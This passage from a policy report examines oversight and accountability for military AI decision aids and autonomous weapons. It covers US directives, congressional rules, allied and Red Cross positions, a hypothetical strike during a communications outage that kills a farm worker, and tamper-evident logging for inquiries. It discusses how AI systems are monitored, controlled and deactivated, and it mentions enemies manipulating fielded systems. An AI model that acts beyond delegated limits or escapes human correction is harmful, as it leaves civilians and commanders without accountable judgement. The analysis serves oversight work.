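Decision aids are also where the military is known to use the most capable AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. The strictest review, which covers autonomous weapons, may therefore not apply to any current use of these models, and their known uses fall under weaker rules.

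One set of those rules is a 2021 Pentagon memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight and monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets or improve tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300. But the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal instruction.

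Recent policy also favours speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed in September 2026. Lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and non-weapons such as passive sensors will not face extensive review. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, as in the earlier calculation for the ambulances. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo also allows conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A decision aid could be approved on the condition that it acts only while its link works, until it has passed tests with the link cut.

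For the ambulances, whoever approves the system should approve the delegation as well as the software. The commander can't give the aid authority they don't have. Brigade headquarters decides whether another unit needs the vehicles more, so it has to agree before the aid may commit them for four hours without asking.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

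The memorandum also ordered a policy within 90 days for governing AI in national security systems, a broader category that could well include targeting aids. The memorandum requires all AI that the security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. A commander who has lost radio contact cannot do either, but the senior medic at the post can do both to some extent, which is another reason to put a person beside the computer. The memorandum does not explain whether limits set in advance would be enough for a machine with nobody beside it.

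Under its passage on accountability, commanders remain accountable for meeting "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The passage doesn't establish who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations, so his question would also cover decision aids. He also feared that an enemy could trigger an incident by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that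 the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the existing directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the existing review process into law. Systems would have to let people supervise them and end their actions, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such a fail-safe would help a crew beside the weapon but not an operator who has lost contact with it. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

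The planned Autonomous Warfare Command makes it less clear who submits a weapon for approval. Directive 3000.09 gives this duty mainly to the military services, defence agencies and US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants similar buying powers for the new command. If Congress grants them, an updated directive should give the command the same duties to test its weapons and submit them for review.

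### The revised targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 assigns responsibility more directly. It makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The revision replaced a September 2024 version, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

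A new chapter on the future of targeting discusses AI that starts actions while people monitor. It warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply. An appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking or "proactive communications", which may be impossible during an outage.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is compatible with the doctrine if it describes current practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. Taken literally, it would also mean that a targeting aid stops when it loses contact with its commander, but neither the statement nor Bloomberg's account mentions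 lost links.

### British, NATO, UN and Red Cross positions

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so a weapon that has lost its communications link could still comply. The ministry's later rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, apply to its AI generally, so they cover decision aids as well as weapons.

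NATO agreed six principles for military AI in 2021. They require clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify who must be able to disengage or deactivate it, or over what link. NATO's members approve their own weapons, so an aid in a multinational headquarters could operate under several national policies. An officer there should find out before an outage which allies' weapons the aid may assign.

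The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 its member states endorsed principles under which people keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. A group of government experts has since worked on possible elements of an agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a treaty. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions don't bind states.

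These talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so an agreement might not cover decision aids that only make recommendations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has taken a position on both kinds of system. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, places and times of use, and supervision that lets a person step in and switch the weapon off in time. That last condition would be hard to meet with a weapon designed to work without a communications link.

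The ICRC accepts that decision aids can help people gather and check information, and that this may sometimes reduce harm to civilians. It insists that people make the judgements the law requires, such as whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. People can use an aid's estimate that a target is 95% likely to be a rocket launcher when they make such a judgement, but an aid that sends the order to fire because the link is down takes that judgement away from them.

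### Control at the moment of force or responsibility through delegation

The ICRC and campaigners for "meaningful human control" want a person to be able to judge an attack close to the time it happens. Their best legal argument is that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who has lost contact with the system can't cancel its attack. The United States has not ratified this protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

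Supporters of prior delegation reply that armies have always used force they could not recall. A gunner can't stop a shell in flight, and an officer may be unable to reach troops already on their way. In their view, human responsibility lies in choosing the target, the weapon and the limits. The United States similarly argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that human judgement over force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. The idea of "meaningful human command" extends this approach to machines that are out of contact for longer.

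The comparison with a shell holds best when the machine attacks a target that a person chose, in surroundings that haven't changed. A shell lands where the gunner aimed it, usually within a minute or two, but a cut-off machine may have hours to encounter things the commander never considered, and it may choose between them. Troops face the same surprises, but they can refuse an unlawful order and a court can try them.

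A last-minute approval may also involve little judgement, as the Minab case suggests. A commander who spends an hour deciding what to delegate may exercise more judgement than one who spends 72 seconds reviewing a recommendation. This supports careful planning, but the plan may no longer fit the situation an hour into an outage.

Criminal law is hard to apply when a machine acts while cut off from its commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if forces under his or her effective control commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would probably have to look at the commander's own decision to use it. Even then, an honest mistake is usually not a crime. The state is still responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, and the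 military can discipline a commander for carelessness without a criminal trial.

### One attack during an outage

Suppose a decision aid at a forward post assigns armed drones to targets. At 14:00 the commander, who is elsewhere, approves an attack on a rocket launcher parked in a wood. The delegation allows the aid to complete an approved attack during an outage if the target stays within one kilometre of its original position and the attack takes place before 15:00.

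The link to the commander fails at 14:10, but the aid can still reach the drone. At 14:20 the launcher moves 600 metres to a farm. The aid recognises it with 95% confidence and, at 14:25, orders the drone to attack. The strike destroys the launcher and kills a farm worker.

The attack doesn't appear to breach either version of Directive 3000.09, because a person had selected this launcher and the aid stayed within its limits of time and area. If the aid had instead attacked a second launcher already at the farm, the 2012 sentence would have prohibited that attack by a semi-autonomous weapon, and the 2023 version would have required senior approval for a system designed to make such attacks.

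People who want a human in control when force is used would say that nobody judged this attack, because the commander weighed the risk to civilians from a strike on a wood and the launcher then moved to a place where people work. They would say the aid should have kept the drone back until somebody could look, even though the launcher might have fired its rockets and caused harm in the meantime.

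Those who base responsibility on the decision to delegate would examine what the commander knew at 14:00. If the map showed a farm within the permitted kilometre, the commander had accepted the risk of an attack there and must answer for it. If the map was out of date, whoever supplied it shares the responsibility. If the aid could not recognise people near a target, the officials who approved it for this use must also explain why.

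A better delegation would have removed much of this disagreement. The commander could have permitted the attack only while the launcher was at least 300 metres from any building on the map or in the drone's view. The aid would then have held back at 14:20, and both sides could have accepted the result. They would still disagree about a forester hidden among the trees. A person watching the drone's camera feed might have noticed the forester or missed the same few pixels the software did.

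Delegation is easier to defend when it states the facts the commander's approval depended on, and when the machine stops if those facts change. Letting the machine decide whether a new situation is acceptable is much harder to defend.

The death of the farm worker also shows how responsibility can spread until nobody seems to have much of it. The commander relied on the map, the approving officials relied on the tests, and the testers relied on a description of how commanders would use the aid. Each organisation can reduce this problem by naming in advance who answers for each of these decisions. The commander would answer for the delegation even if somebody else answered for the map.

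### Records for an inquiry

An inquiry into the farm attack would have to establish what each person knew and what data each program had at the time. Memory is unreliable evidence of this, as the recordings from the USS Vincennes showed.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the commander approve? | The proposal as it appeared, with the map, the age of the data and the alternatives shown |
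| What was the aid allowed to do? | The version of the delegation it held when the link failed |
| When was contact lost? | Heartbeat logs from both ends, including messages that never arrived |
| What information did the aid have? | The original images and reports, with the time of each observation |
| Why did it order the attack? | Its software and model versions, settings, confidence figures and the rules it applied |
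| Could anyone have stopped it? | Names of people with access to the aid, what they saw and what they did |
| Why was the aid in use? | Test results, known faults, legal reviews, waivers and the signatures of those who approved it |

Investigators can easily overlook messages that never arrived. If the commander sent "cancel the attack" at 14:22 and the message was lost, it would appear in the log at the commander's end but not in the aid's. Investigators would know from the first log that the commander had tried to prevent the strike, and could ask why there was no other way to get the message through.

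Existing rules cover part of this list. The 2023 directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit but doesn't specify what to save. New Pentagon software rules require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use when AI helps generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such a record would help investigators find the source of a fault, but it wouldn't show what the aid calculated at 14:25. The Senate committee's draft is closer to what investigators need because it covers the data and logic behind the choice of target.

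If the aid uses a language model, the investigators should have the exact input, the settings and the original output, since the model may give a different answer or explanation later. Running the model many times on the same input and settings would show whether the recommendation was typical or a rare mistake.

The records have to survive the outage and the attack. Four hours of video at 1 megabit a second takes up 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card but would take about 17 days to send over a link of 9,600 bits a second, so the aid should store everything locally. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so it should send its last images to the aid before the attack if it can.

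The aid should write each decision to its log before it acts, because a crash or an enemy strike might prevent it from doing so afterwards. It should also log the actions it rejected. Otherwise an inquiry could examine a wrongful attack but not a failure to help, such as leaving the six people at the bridge without an ambulance.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. The software can give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so altering one entry makes every later code wrong. Somebody could still recalculate all the codes, so the aid should send the latest one to another computer whenever it has a link. An office independent of both the unit and the supplier should keep the copies, since both may be under investigation. The Senate committee's draft would also create a central collection of failures and near misses,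 which could reveal a fault shared by several posts before it killed anyone.
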